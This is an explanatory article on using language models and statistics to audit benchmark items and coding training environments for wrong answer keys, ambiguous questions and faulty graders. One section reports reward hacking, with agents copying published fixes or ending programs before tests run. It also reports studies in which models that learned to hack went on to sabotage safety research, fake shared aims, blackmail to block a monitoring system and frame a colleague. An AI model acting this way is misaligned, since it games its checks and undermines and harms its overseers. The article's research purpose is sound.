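# Using language models to audit benchmark items and training environments for flaws

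## What can be wrong with a benchmark item or a training environment?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that developers use to measure what an AI model can do. A training environment is a similar set of tasks used for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores are meaningful only if the tasks are sound, and many are not. Some tasks have a wrong answer marked as correct, and others give full marks to work that doesn't do what the task requires. An audit is a systematic check for such flaws, and developers increasingly use language models, which can both read and run a task's code, to carry it out.

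### One item and one task

The simplest unit is the item, which is one question and its answer key (the answer recorded as correct). *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), a news article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), describes a question whose key was "$5". The question and key were fine, but the grader (the tests, script or model that scores an attempt) marked "5 dollars" and "$5.00" as wrong because it treated a different format as a different answer.

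Agents are models that work by running commands and editing files, and their tasks contain more than a question. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's task into four parts: the instruction, the environment in which the agent works, a reference solution from the task's author, and the grader. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes one such task, pylint-4551, from a benchmark of 500 repair jobs from open-source Python projects. The instruction is a user's complaint that pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of Python code, ignores type hints, the notes in which programmers declare what kind of value a variable holds. The user would like the diagram to show `a : String`. The environment holds the project's code as it stood before the repair. The reference solution is the change that the project's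 developers eventually made, and the grader is a set of tests, hidden from the agent, that came with that change.

Those tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name the developers happened to choose for their own repair and that the complaint does not mention. An agent can make pyreverse read type hints correctly, put the code in a function with a different name, and still fail with an import error before any test checks a diagram.

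### Two directions of error

The grader of pylint-4551 rejects correct work, but a grader can also accept incorrect work. If the tests had compared only the diagram for the one class that the user quoted, an agent could have passed by printing `a : String` for every variable named `a`, without reading any type hints. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case in SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 training tasks. A model's patch to the data-analysis library pandas passed every test, but a counterexample script then showed that the patch ignored an option called `into`.

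Most papers call a grader's rejection of correct work a false negative and its acceptance of incorrect work a false positive. An auditor that reports a nonexistent defect also produces a false positive, so "false rejection" and "false acceptance" are clearer names for a grader's mistakes.

On a benchmark, a false rejection understates what a model can do and a false acceptance overstates it. When the score becomes a reward, the two mistakes also affect what the model learns. An agent whose sound pyreverse patch fails because it lacks the name `get_annotation` gets no reward for good work, and mostly it just learns more slowly. An agent that earns the reward by printing `a : String` everywhere is rewarded for bad work and will do more of it. An exploit is a way like this to obtain the score without doing the intended task, and reward hacking is a model's use of an exploit to raise its score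 or reward. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) treats reward hacking as a special case of false acceptance. In reward hacking the agent plays an active part, for instance by fetching the published repair from the internet, whereas an ordinary false acceptance results merely from a gap in the tests.

A grader that falsely rejects solutions written without inside knowledge inflates the relative standing of models that have seen the answer. Another task in OpenAI's audit requires a parameter called `edit_only` that the instruction does not explicitly mention. GPT-5.2 supplied it, and its written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. It solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Zhang and colleagues found the same problem in training. One issue calls for a warning message without giving the wording, but the hidden test requires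 the original developers' exact sentence. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. The two that passed had reproduced the original sentence, and four others failed only because of their wording.

### The usual defects

An instruction can be ambiguous. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that reads "sort the records" when the test accepts only descending order by a secondary key that the prompt never names. An answer key can list a wrong answer as correct, and a reference solution can also be wrong. In ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, Tu and colleagues found a task whose instruction names one data file while its reference solution reads another. The environment can also be missing a resource that the task requires. In another example from Wang and colleagues, the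 agent has to inspect a project's history with the program git, which isn't installed.

Narrow tests accept only one of several valid solutions, as in pylint-4551. Other tests check for something the instruction doesn't mention. One task in OpenAI's audit describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests cover three. The instruction and the grader can also contradict each other. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions a task whose description calls for one space where the hidden test expects two.

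Weak tests check too little of what the instruction requests, so incomplete work passes. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* lists them among the four main faults of a later benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Answers leak when the agent can find the solution instead of working it out. The Decoder reports that some models copied solutions from the project's change history. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a model developer's technical report, describes an agent that installed a published release of the package pytest and searched its source code for a more recent fix. A model may also have memorized the answer from its training data, which no change to the environment can undo.

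Ambiguity, missing resources and narrow tests mainly cause false rejections, while weak tests and leaks mainly cause false acceptances. A wrong answer key causes both, because the grader rejects the right answer and accepts the wrong answer listed in the key.

### From labels to test suites

Concern about such errors predates agents. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) searched ten widely used image, text and audio datasets. Their algorithm compared each label with the probabilities that a trained classifier gave to the alternatives, and flagged the likeliest mistakes. Five crowd workers then judged each flagged example they received, and a label counted as wrong if fewer than three of them agreed with it. On average, at least 3.3% of a dataset's labels were wrong by this measure, and the figure was about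 6% for the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Judging whether a hidden test suite treats every valid repair fairly is much harder than judging whether a photograph shows a tiger, even for specialists. Three software engineers independently reviewed each candidate task for SWE-bench Verified, yet pylint-4551 was still included. Wang and colleagues, whose own audit found major issues in 25.7% of tasks across 168 benchmarks, argue that the experts who write tasks are the least likely to notice their own unstated assumptions. Tu and colleagues add that many faults are mismatches between parts of a task. For example, one instruction in ScienceAgentBench asks for molecules in a chemical notation called SMILES, but the grader searches the output for the drug name "Foscarnet". Each part looks reasonable alone, and several rounds of human review missed the mismatch.

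An audit produces findings, that is, reported defects, and some of them will be mistaken. Two ratios describe how well the auditor did:

- Precision = findings that are real defects ÷ all findings.
- Recall = real defects that the audit found ÷ all real defects present.

In Northcutt and colleagues' study, crowd workers confirmed an average of 51% of the flagged labels as errors, which is the algorithm's precision. The rate ranged from 15 of 100 flagged images of handwritten digits to 275 of 307 flagged sound clips. In Stanford HAI's article, 84% of the questions flagged by a method combining statistics with a language model had demonstrable flaws. Recall is harder to establish because its denominator includes defects that nobody has noticed. The crowd workers of 2021 saw only flagged examples, so the 3.3% is a lower bound. An auditor that reports one glaring error and stops has 100% precision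 but misses every other defect. Estimating recall requires a known-defect set, which is a list of confirmed defects to score the audit against, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on the quality of that list.

### Why training environments need the check first

When a benchmark item turns out to be flawed, the benchmark's maintainers can correct or delete it and recompute the scores. Stanford HAI reports that after one such revision, DeepSeek-R1 moved from third lowest in a comparison to second place. A flawed training task is harder to correct because the reward has already changed the model by the time anyone notices the flaw, and removing the task does not undo that change.

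How a bad grade affects the model depends on the training method. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, the model makes several attempts at each task, and attempt i with reward rᵢ receives an "advantage"

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. In the group of eight with the warning message, two attempts earned 1 and six earned 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The two attempts with the remembered sentence have advantages of roughly +1.7 each. The other six have advantages of roughly −0.6 each, including the four whose only fault was their wording. If all eight attempts had failed, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the task.

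A flawed task does more harm in training if the model sometimes passes it than if the model never does. Zhang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 512 unaudited tasks. Of these, 57 had tests that reject correct repairs, and the model had failed them in every trial attempt. They made up 11.1% of the groups of attempts in training but only 0.9% of the groups from which the model could learn anything. Another 85 tasks had the same kind of flaw, but the model sometimes passed them, and they made up 19.5% of the groups it could learn from. Developers often drop tasks that a model never solves, which removes the flawed tasks with little effect on training and keeps the ones with more. Models trained on the same number of audited tasks, matched in difficulty, scored 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points higher on two held-out benchmarks than models trained on the original tasks. Dropping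 the never-solved tasks gave no such gain. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the study used one base model and three runs per set, but every run on audited tasks gained more, averaged over both benchmarks, than every run on the originals.

The evidence on false acceptances is less clear. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) inverted the test results for randomly chosen groups of attempts at short Python problems. With up to 20% of groups inverted, the average loss stayed within one percentage point, although the confidence intervals allow for a larger loss. But they chose the errors at random each time, whereas a weak test suite accepts the same wrong program on every attempt, as *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) observes. A model can learn an error that repeats.

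Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*) built systematic errors into the grader of an arithmetic exercise. When the grader rejected correct answers in a certain format, the model stopped using that format and its performance caught up to the normal level. When the grader accepted any output containing the word "Certainly", true performance stalled below that level. When the accepted word was "python", true performance fell almost to zero, because the model started writing imitation Python sessions with an arbitrary number as the result.

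Repetition alone does not guarantee such an outcome. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* trained models on naturally weak tests, and the models still improved while the amount of wrongly rewarded code stayed flat. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, conclude from 58 studies that the harm depends less on how often a grader errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. Their conclusion fits the results above, though their evidence comes mostly from mathematics and small models.

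Two studies differ on whether strengthening the tests for repair tasks in whole software projects improves training. Zhang and colleagues added tests that caught a quarter of the false acceptances and saw no detectable change in held-out scores. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) compared training on 4,889 tasks with their original tests and with strengthened ones, keeping everything else the same. Training with the strengthened tests reached a score of 59.1 after 200 steps, while training with the original tests had scored no higher than 55.5 by step 350. Coverage may explain the difference, since Zhang and colleagues strengthened the tests for only 143 of 512 tasks, while *Arctic-SWE* used only tasks whose tests had already been found too loose. However, the *Arctic-SWE* result comes from single runs, and the held-out benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues used also accept some wrong patches, so the scores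 could not have shown whether the model wrote fewer such patches.

Models that learn to reward hack in training may also misbehave in other tasks. In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to hack in the company's production coding environments went on to sabotage safety research and pretend to share their developers' aims in unrelated evaluations. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) recreated the experiment with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They took 103 programming problems, made the tests deliberately wrong, and hinted to the model how to cheat, for instance by ending the program before any test could run. As the model learned to hack, other misconduct also increased, such as blackmail to stop the introduction of a monitoring system or framing a colleague for a legal violation. Misconduct did not increase in runs that never learned to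 hack, and mostly did not increase in runs where the prompt described hacking as acceptable, so how the model interprets the exploit seems to matter as well as the exploit itself.

The effect does not always appear. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four open models at the UK AI Security Institute and compared them with models trained the same way but with the exploits disabled. Most of their models learned to hack, but wider misalignment appeared inconsistently. One run of a 7-billion-parameter model framed the colleague in 65% of trials, while the largest model hardly changed when it learned to hack from hints in its prompt. Both teams also told their models about the exploits in advance, through prompts or specially written training documents, so neither result shows how often hacking would arise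 unaided. Closing the loopholes before training kept misalignment low in Jose and Stastny's runs, but one of Golechha and colleagues' comparison models became slightly more misaligned even though it had nothing to exploit.

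## How does a model find a wrong answer key or an ambiguous question?

A benchmark item has nothing to execute, so a model can audit it by reading. One item in RedSage-Bench, a collection of cybersecurity questions, asks for the total length of an internet packet with a 20-byte header and a 32-byte payload. The choices are 84, 52, 60 and 72 bytes, and the answer key is 60. Under the standard for these packets, the total length includes both the header and the data, so the right answer is 52. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) found this error with the help of language models in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*.

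Two methods can expose a bad item. In re-answering, models answer the question several times without seeing the answer key, and the auditor compares their answers with the key. In rubric judging, a model reads the question, the choices and the key and checks them against written criteria.

In re-answering, the auditor asks one or more models the question several times without showing them the key, varying the prompt or sampling the output randomly. It takes the final answer from each reply, treats equivalent answers such as "52" and "52 bytes" as the same, and picks the most common one. Its confidence in that answer is either the share of replies that gave it or the average probability that the models assigned to it. If the answer differs from the key and the confidence exceeds a set threshold, the auditor reports the question. Without a threshold, it would also report questions that are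 merely hard for the models, on which their answers vary widely.

Rubric judging begins with a list of possible defects, each with a definition and ideally some examples. The model receives the whole item, including the answer key, checks it for each defect, and returns a verdict with a reason. Because it sees all the choices, it can notice that two of them are correct, which a single answer would not reveal. But seeing the key may also lead the model to argue for a wrong answer that it would never have given on its own.

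*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes how mathematicians built a set of questions at a workshop and used language models to check them before release. Five models attempted each question without seeing the answer, and many contributors revised their questions, and sometimes their answers, after reading the models' replies. After the workshop, a language model reviewed every submission for mathematical typos, inconsistencies, missing content and reasoning errors.

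### Confident disagreement with the key

In an early test of re-answering, *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), Nahum, Calderon and colleagues took 160 examples from each of four datasets whose labels record whether a short text is factually consistent with a source. Four models of the time (GPT-4, PaLM 2, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B) relabelled every example under four different prompts. The researchers then averaged the probabilities for each possible label across all the models and prompts. They took the label with the highest average as the prediction and used that average as its confidence.

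In one example, the source describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the text to check is "She is the nominee in 2016." The dataset labeled the text "inconsistent", but the models gave "consistent" a probability of 0.98, and the experts also judged it consistent.

The models disagreed with 17.5% to 39.4% of the labels, depending on the dataset. Two experts, who were also study authors, reviewed the disagreements in shuffled order without seeing the original label or the models' label. They found the original wrong in 6.2% to 21.2% of all examples. Dividing the error rate by the disagreement rate gives the share of disagreements in which the original label was wrong, which was about 62% for the best dataset, a collection of dialogues, and about 28% for the worst, a collection of paraphrases. Confident models were right to disagree much more often, and over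 two-thirds of the labels they contradicted with more than 95% confidence were wrong. Detection also improved as the researchers added models and prompts to the ensemble.

As in Northcutt and colleagues' study, reviewers saw only the disputed labels, so they missed any error that the models shared with the original annotators.

Auditors can also reuse answers from ordinary test runs. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) took the medical benchmark questions that all twelve models in their main comparison had missed and picked out those on which at least eight had chosen the same answer. Such agreement is a reason to check the question, but it doesn't prove that the key is wrong. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, lists four possible reasons why nearly every model might contradict the key: a difficult question, ambiguous wording, a defensible alternative answer,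 or a mistake in the key.

### Checking an item against written criteria

The best-known early test of a model as judge used MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues first had 14 experts check 100 questions from each subject by hand. The experts asked whether the question and choices were clear, whether exactly one choice was correct, and whether it matched the key. From this sample, known as MMLU-Redux, the researchers estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error. In virology, 57% of the sampled questions did. The key for one formal logic question marks (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as wrong, although the two formulas are equivalent.

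Gema and colleagues then used the experts' labels to test four models, which had to call each question "ok" or "not ok". The models did badly. The best score was 41.9 out of 100 on F2, which combines precision and recall but gives more weight to recall. Claude 3 Opus achieved it with relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia added to the prompt. With those paragraphs, it found 83% of the flawed questions, compared with 27% without them, but the published scores imply that only about 15% of the questions it flagged were actually flawed. Most of the improvement came from flagging many more questions.

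Both models and rubrics have improved greatly since then. BenchMarker (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) is a toolkit that checks multiple-choice items for contamination, shortcuts and writing errors.

Contamination here means that the item is on the web, so a model may have memorized it. The toolkit searches Google for the question and its answer, and GPT-5 judges whether the item appears in the results, exactly or almost exactly. A page that only contains the relevant fact does not count.

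A shortcut is a cue in the answer choices that reveals the right answer without the question. To find shortcuts, the toolkit shows three models only the choices and has each one pick an answer and guess the question. It reports a shortcut if most of them pick the right choice but the guessed question differs from the real one. A matching guess is less worrying, because the models have in effect reconstructed the question and answered it. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, models could answer 83% of the items from the choices alone, but only 6% counted as shortcuts.

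For writing errors, the toolkit applies a rubric of 19 rules from research on student exams. Each rule has its own prompt, with a definition and six examples. The rules fall roughly into three groups:

| What the rules protect | The 19 rules |
|---|---|
| A clear question | The question has a single focus; it states the whole problem; its language is clear; it has no unnecessary information; it avoids "not" and "except"; it has no blanks to fill in; the choices avoid vague terms such as "often" |
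| A sound set of choices | Exactly one choice is best; the wrong choices are plausible; no choice combines others ("A and B only"); no "all of the above"; no "none of the above"; numbers appear in ascending order |
| No giveaways | The choices fit the question grammatically; the answer does not repeat words from the question; there are no logical cues; the answer does not combine elements that recur in the other choices; the choices have similar lengths; there are no unjustified absolute terms |

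None of these rules covers whether the key is correct. A judge applying them to the packet question could object that 84, 52, 60 and 72 are out of order and still miss that the key is wrong. The rubric therefore complements re-answering but cannot replace it.

Balepur and colleagues compared their judges with 8,042 human judgments. They report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

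κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The best judges reached 0.61 for shortcuts, 0.53 for writing errors and 0.44 for contamination. In the contamination test, 86% of the findings were real, but the judge missed many contaminated items because Google's programming interface returned fewer results than its public search page. The human labels are also imperfect, since a second annotator agreed with the first on 84% of the contamination and shortcut labels and on at least 85% of the labels for each writing rule.

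The judges did worse on exams that educators wrote for students. The best of the 23 general-purpose models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a kappa of 0.33 on these exams. Its verdicts were right 86% of the time, but calling every item sound would have been right 93% of the time. An older tool that researchers tuned on those exams reached a kappa of 0.48.

The team then audited up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks. The toolkit found 47% of TruthfulQA items online. Every HellaSwag item it checked broke at least two writing rules; HellaSwag is a commonsense test with machine-written answer choices. Benchmarks taken from student exams had fewer writing errors than those written by crowd workers or programs, but more of their items were online, often in study aids.

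Education researchers consider an item unacceptable if it breaks two or more rules. In 7 of the 12 benchmarks, over 90% of items did so. That figure reflects the strictness of the rubric as much as the quality of the benchmarks. One of the paper's examples of a violation is a question that begins "Winter in the Northern Hemisphere means" and leaves the choices to finish the sentence, a format that doesn't make the question unanswerable.

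Still, the rules identify something that affects scores. In all 11 benchmarks that allowed a comparison, models were less accurate on items with two or more writing errors than on the rest. Removing those items moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third place to first among ten models and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from second to fourth, while removing the same number of items at random moved each by one place. Badly written items might also be harder for other reasons, so bad writing may not explain all of the drop in accuracy.

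The toolkit also found that attempts to repair two benchmarks made some flaws more common. MMLU-Pro made MMLU harder by adding wrong choices written by a language model. The share of items with implausible wrong choices rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with more than one correct choice rose from 10% to 22%. For example, one question asks how much an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The key is "zero", but a model had added "does not change", which means the same thing, as a wrong choice. GoldenSwag, a revision of HellaSwag, cut the share of items with several correct answers from 18% to 4%, but grammatical mismatches between question and choices rose from 68% to 79%.

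Balepur and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 items from TruthfulQA, along with the errors the toolkit had detected, and asked it to repair the items. The share with two or more errors fell from 97% to 64%, but 56% of the rewritten items had a new error. These figures come from the same imperfect judges, so some of the new errors may be false positives. After every repair, an item needs a new audit against all the rules, not only the one that prompted the change.

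### Why most findings can be false

Even a fairly good auditor can produce mostly false findings, because sound items usually far outnumber flawed ones. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 items are flawed. An auditor with 80% recall finds 40 of them. If it also wrongly flags 10% of the 950 sound items, it adds 95 false findings. Its precision is 40 ÷ (40 + 95), or about 30%. Changing one number at a time shows which ones matter:

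| Flawed items in 1,000 | Recall | Sound items wrongly flagged | Real findings | False findings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 10% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 10% | 50 | 95 | 34% |
| 50 | 80% | 1% | 40 | about 10 | 81% |
| 420 | 80% | 10% | 336 | 58 | 85% |

Reducing false alarms greatly improves an auditor's precision, while even perfect recall barely improves it. The same auditor also has much higher precision on a benchmark with more flawed items, so a precision measured on one benchmark does not carry over to another.

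The cybersecurity audit that found the packet question is a real case similar to the first row. Berriche and colleagues flagged a question whenever at least half of the models with a readable answer chose the same answer against the key. This gave 1,140 findings in 48,662 questions. GPT-5.4 then checked 998 of the findings by searching authoritative sources such as official vulnerability databases. It confirmed that the key was wrong in 238 cases (23.8%) and found the key correct in 653 (65.4%). In another 16, it found both the key and the models' answer wrong, and the remaining 91 were uncertain. Human annotators reviewed 50 of these verdicts and confirmed 46.

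FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished and very difficult mathematics problems that few people are qualified to check, resembles the last row. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid. A human review followed, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the new version, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

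In the first row of the table, an expert has to read 135 findings instead of 1,000 items, and should expect to dismiss about seven in ten. Ten flawed items remain among the 865 that nobody reads. Acting on the findings without expert review would damage the benchmark. Deleting every flagged item would remove 95 sound ones. If re-answering produced the flags, these would tend to be questions that the models confidently get wrong, which a benchmark of hard questions should keep. Replacing each key with the models' answer would be worse, because it would put errors into 95 correct items to fix at most 40.

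A second automatic check can first reduce the number of findings to review. If it had the same error rates as the first auditor and made its mistakes independently, it would keep 32 of the 40 real findings and only 9 or 10 of the 95 false ones, raising precision to about 77%. But two models often make the same mistakes, so the improvement will usually be smaller. The cybersecurity audit avoided some of this overlap by having its second check look up evidence instead of answering again.

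Whether experts see a model's criticism before judging an item also matters. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), five copies of an auditor agent examined MedCalc, a test of clinical calculations. Of the 1,047 items, 279 were marked as suspicious by at least four copies. A physician reviewed seven cases and agreed with the auditors in all of them, but a sample that small is still statistically compatible with a precision of about 60%. The physician had also read the auditors' criticism of each key before judging it, whereas the experts in the study by Nahum and colleagues did not know which label came from the models.

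### Models as witnesses, experts as judges

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of checking more thoroughly than any other audit so far. It covers Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from many fields, and splits each item into the question, the final answer and the rationale, which is the question writer's worked solution. Most tests score only the final answer, but a gap in the rationale can reveal a missing assumption or a wrong key.

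In the first stage, outside experts judged each part of each item. Several leading models also attempted each question, with eight samples per question, and their answers were compared with the key using another prompt that allowed for different ways of writing the same result. Experts inside the project then weighed both kinds of evidence, and could re-examine a question if every strong model failed it. An item passed only if there was positive reason to think its question and answer were both sound, and the models' agreement with the key did not count as proof. Only 668 items passed this stage unchanged.

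The second stage covered items that seemed fixable without changing what they tested. Two independent teams of experts each proposed a correction. Models proposed others and were told to leave the answer empty when uncertain. A model was also given a separate prompt to audit the repaired question, answer and rationale. The project's own experts again made the final decision, choosing one proposal or combining several. The stage produced 1,143 revised items. The remaining 689 stayed in a separate set, each with a note on why it was uncertain and what kind of specialist could settle it.

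Some of the 1,143 revised items needed changes only to the rationale, so not all of them had wrong keys. Most defects in the answers were incorrect answers, which made up 97% of answer defects in biology and medicine and around 70% or more in the other four fields.

On items with a changed question or answer, models scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher after the revision. This is consistent with flawed items having lowered their scores, but it does not show that every revision was right. Models had helped to propose the corrections, so some keys may have been changed to be closer to the answers that models tend to give. The experts had authority over every change, which limits that risk. A new group of experts who had seen neither the models' answers nor the old keys could measure how much of it remains.

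### Finding a second defensible reading

A capable model that answers carefully will usually contradict a wrong key. An ambiguous question may produce no such conflict, because the model can choose the same reading as the question's writer, give the writer's answer every time, and so appear to confirm the key. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models recognize ambiguity but rarely ask for clarification. Its 575 ambiguous questions averaged about 4.3 readings each, so a model that simply answers such a question under one reading leaves several others unmentioned.

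When a question is ambiguous, a model's repeated answers sometimes split between the question's possible readings. Asked for the capital of Georgia, a model may answer Tbilisi or Atlanta, depending on whether it takes Georgia to be the country or the US state. But a model's answers also vary when it lacks the relevant information, and *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) argues that methods based on variety confuse these two causes. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) measured how well disagreement among answers separates ambiguous questions from clear ones. It used the chance that a randomly chosen ambiguous question gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen clear one, which would be 0.5 if scores were random. Across three families of fairly small models and four datasets, the results ranged from 0.50 to 0.65.

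Asking a model directly whether a question is ambiguous is also unreliable, even with strong models, according to *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*. The paper instead looks for a logical conflict between valid answers. An auditor can apply this idea by writing out a second reading of the question, answering it under each reading, and checking whether the answers conflict. Someone then has to decide whether a competent reader could really hold the second reading, because almost any sentence allows some far-fetched interpretation, and an auditor that accepts them all will flag nearly every question.

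Missing context is especially easy to overlook. MMLU's professional law questions assume US law but don't always specify it, and a model that makes the same assumption won't detect the omission. A model's confidence is a weak clue to whether a question is flawed. When Zhai and colleagues repaired faulty question statements in HLE, the models' average confidence on those items rose by about 2 to 11 percentage points, which is too little to identify a bad question by itself.

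One of their corrections shows that it can be hard to tell a wrong key from an ambiguous question. The item asks about speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes text and a larger target model accepts or rejects it. It asks for the expected acceptance rate when the same model is used as both draft and target. The original key was "less than 1", because graphics chips run the two roles with slightly different arithmetic. The revised key is exactly 1, the theoretical value. The project classified the old key as incorrect, but one could also call the question ambiguous, since the answer in theory differs from the answer on real hardware.

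Experts disagree about such cases, more in some subjects than in others. When annotators for Gema and colleagues independently judged whether questions had errors, their agreement, measured by kappa, was 1.0 in formal logic and 0.95 in college chemistry, but 0.67 in virology and 0.64 in human sexuality. For Nahum and colleagues, two experts reviewed factual consistency, and their kappa rose from 0.486 to 0.851 only after they discussed their differences. An auditor scored against one expert's initial labels would have been marked wrong wherever the two disagreed and it agreed with the other.

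Among the items that failed the first stage of the HLE review, reviewers also reached definite verdicts more often in mathematics than in physics. They judged over 92% of the mathematics questions validly stated, and when an answer was at fault, they could usually say so definitely. In physics, they accepted only 30% of the question statements and marked most of the others uncertain. If an auditor calls one of those uncertain questions ambiguous, nobody can yet count the finding as true or false, so any precision reported for physics depends on how the reviewers treat undecided cases.

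## What can many models' answers reveal about a bad item?

Re-answering counts how many models contradict a key but doesn't account for which ones. If only weak models miss a question, it is probably hard. If strong models miss it and weak ones match the key, the key may be wrong. An auditor can look for this pattern in a table of results without reading the question. In the invented example below, 1 means a model's answer matched the key and 0 means it did not.

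| Model's score on the rest of the benchmark | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 45% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 65% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 75% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 85% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Correlation with the score | 0.65 | 0.83 | −0.68 | 0 | none |

Item 1 is easy and item 2 is hard, but stronger models do better on both, as they should on a sound item. Item 3 is suspect because the two best models fail it and the two worst pass. Success on item 4 is unrelated to ability. Every model fails item 5, so its correlation with ability can't be calculated, and we can't tell from the results whether it is very hard or broken.

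*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calculated the correlation in the last row for 567 MMLU questions, using results from 66 models. One question that looked sound had a correlation of 0.84. Two others had correlations near or below zero, because weak models sometimes matched the key where stronger ones missed it.

### The slope of an item

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, describes each item with a curve instead of a single correlation. In its two-parameter form, the chance that a model gets an item right is

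P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Here "correct" means only that the answer matched the key, θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a its discrimination, which sets how steeply the chance of success changes with ability. A model whose ability equals b succeeds half the time. Software estimates all three parameters from the table of results, usually on a scale where the average model has an ability of 0 and most lie between −2 and 2.

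Suppose an item has b = 0 and a = 1.5. A model with an ability of −1 has an 18% chance of giving the recorded answer, and a model with an ability of 1 has an 82% chance. If a is −1.5 instead, the two chances swap. So when a is negative, more capable models are less likely to give the recorded answer, and the most obvious explanation is a wrong key.

If an item's discrimination (a) is near zero, its curve is almost flat, so stronger models are barely more likely than weaker ones to answer it correctly. The question may be ambiguous, two choices may be equivalent, or the grader may reject correct answers because of their format. The item may also be sound but too hard for the models tested. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) found the lowest average discrimination in MMLU's college mathematics, abstract algebra and high school mathematics, which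 were also relatively difficult subjects for the models.

A flat curve also makes the estimated difficulty, b, meaningless. If models of every ability pass an item about 20% of the time, a discrimination, a, of 0.01 implies a difficulty of about 139, while 0.02 implies about 69. An auditor should therefore ignore b when a is close to zero.

### One ability and three statistics

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, used patterns like these to search nine benchmarks for flawed items, on subjects from school mathematics to medical exams and AI safety. They assumed that a model's total score captures everything its results can reveal about its ability, as developers do, often without stating it, when they report a single score. They also assumed that, once ability is known, success on one item doesn't help predict success on another. Together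 these assumptions imply that the benchmark measures one ability and that every item has the same positive slope. A stronger model then has a better chance on every item, so items should not correlate negatively with each other or with the total.

The researchers looked for violations with three statistics:

- The average tetrachoric correlation treats each right or wrong result as the visible side of a hidden, continuous quantity. It estimates how strongly those hidden quantities are related for each pair of items, then averages an item's correlations with all the others.
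- The scalability coefficient adds up how much an item's results vary together with those of the other items, and compares the sum with what chance would produce.
- The item-total correlation compares an item's results with the models' total scores, much like the last row of the table above.

They first tried all three on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in which earlier reviewers had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid. All three found invalid questions faster than two simpler measures of disagreement among models. None found them all, and each flagged a somewhat different set. The expert who checked the flagged questions also found 16 invalid ones that the earlier reviewers had missed.

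For the full audit, the researchers ranked each benchmark's questions by tetrachoric correlation and had reviewers check the 50 most suspicious by hand. The reviewers included a native Thai speaker for a set of Thai exams and two medical professionals for the medical questions. In the highest of nine results, they confirmed flaws in 42 of the 50 questions, or 84%, which is the figure in Stanford HAI's article. It measures how well the statistics work without the help of a language model.

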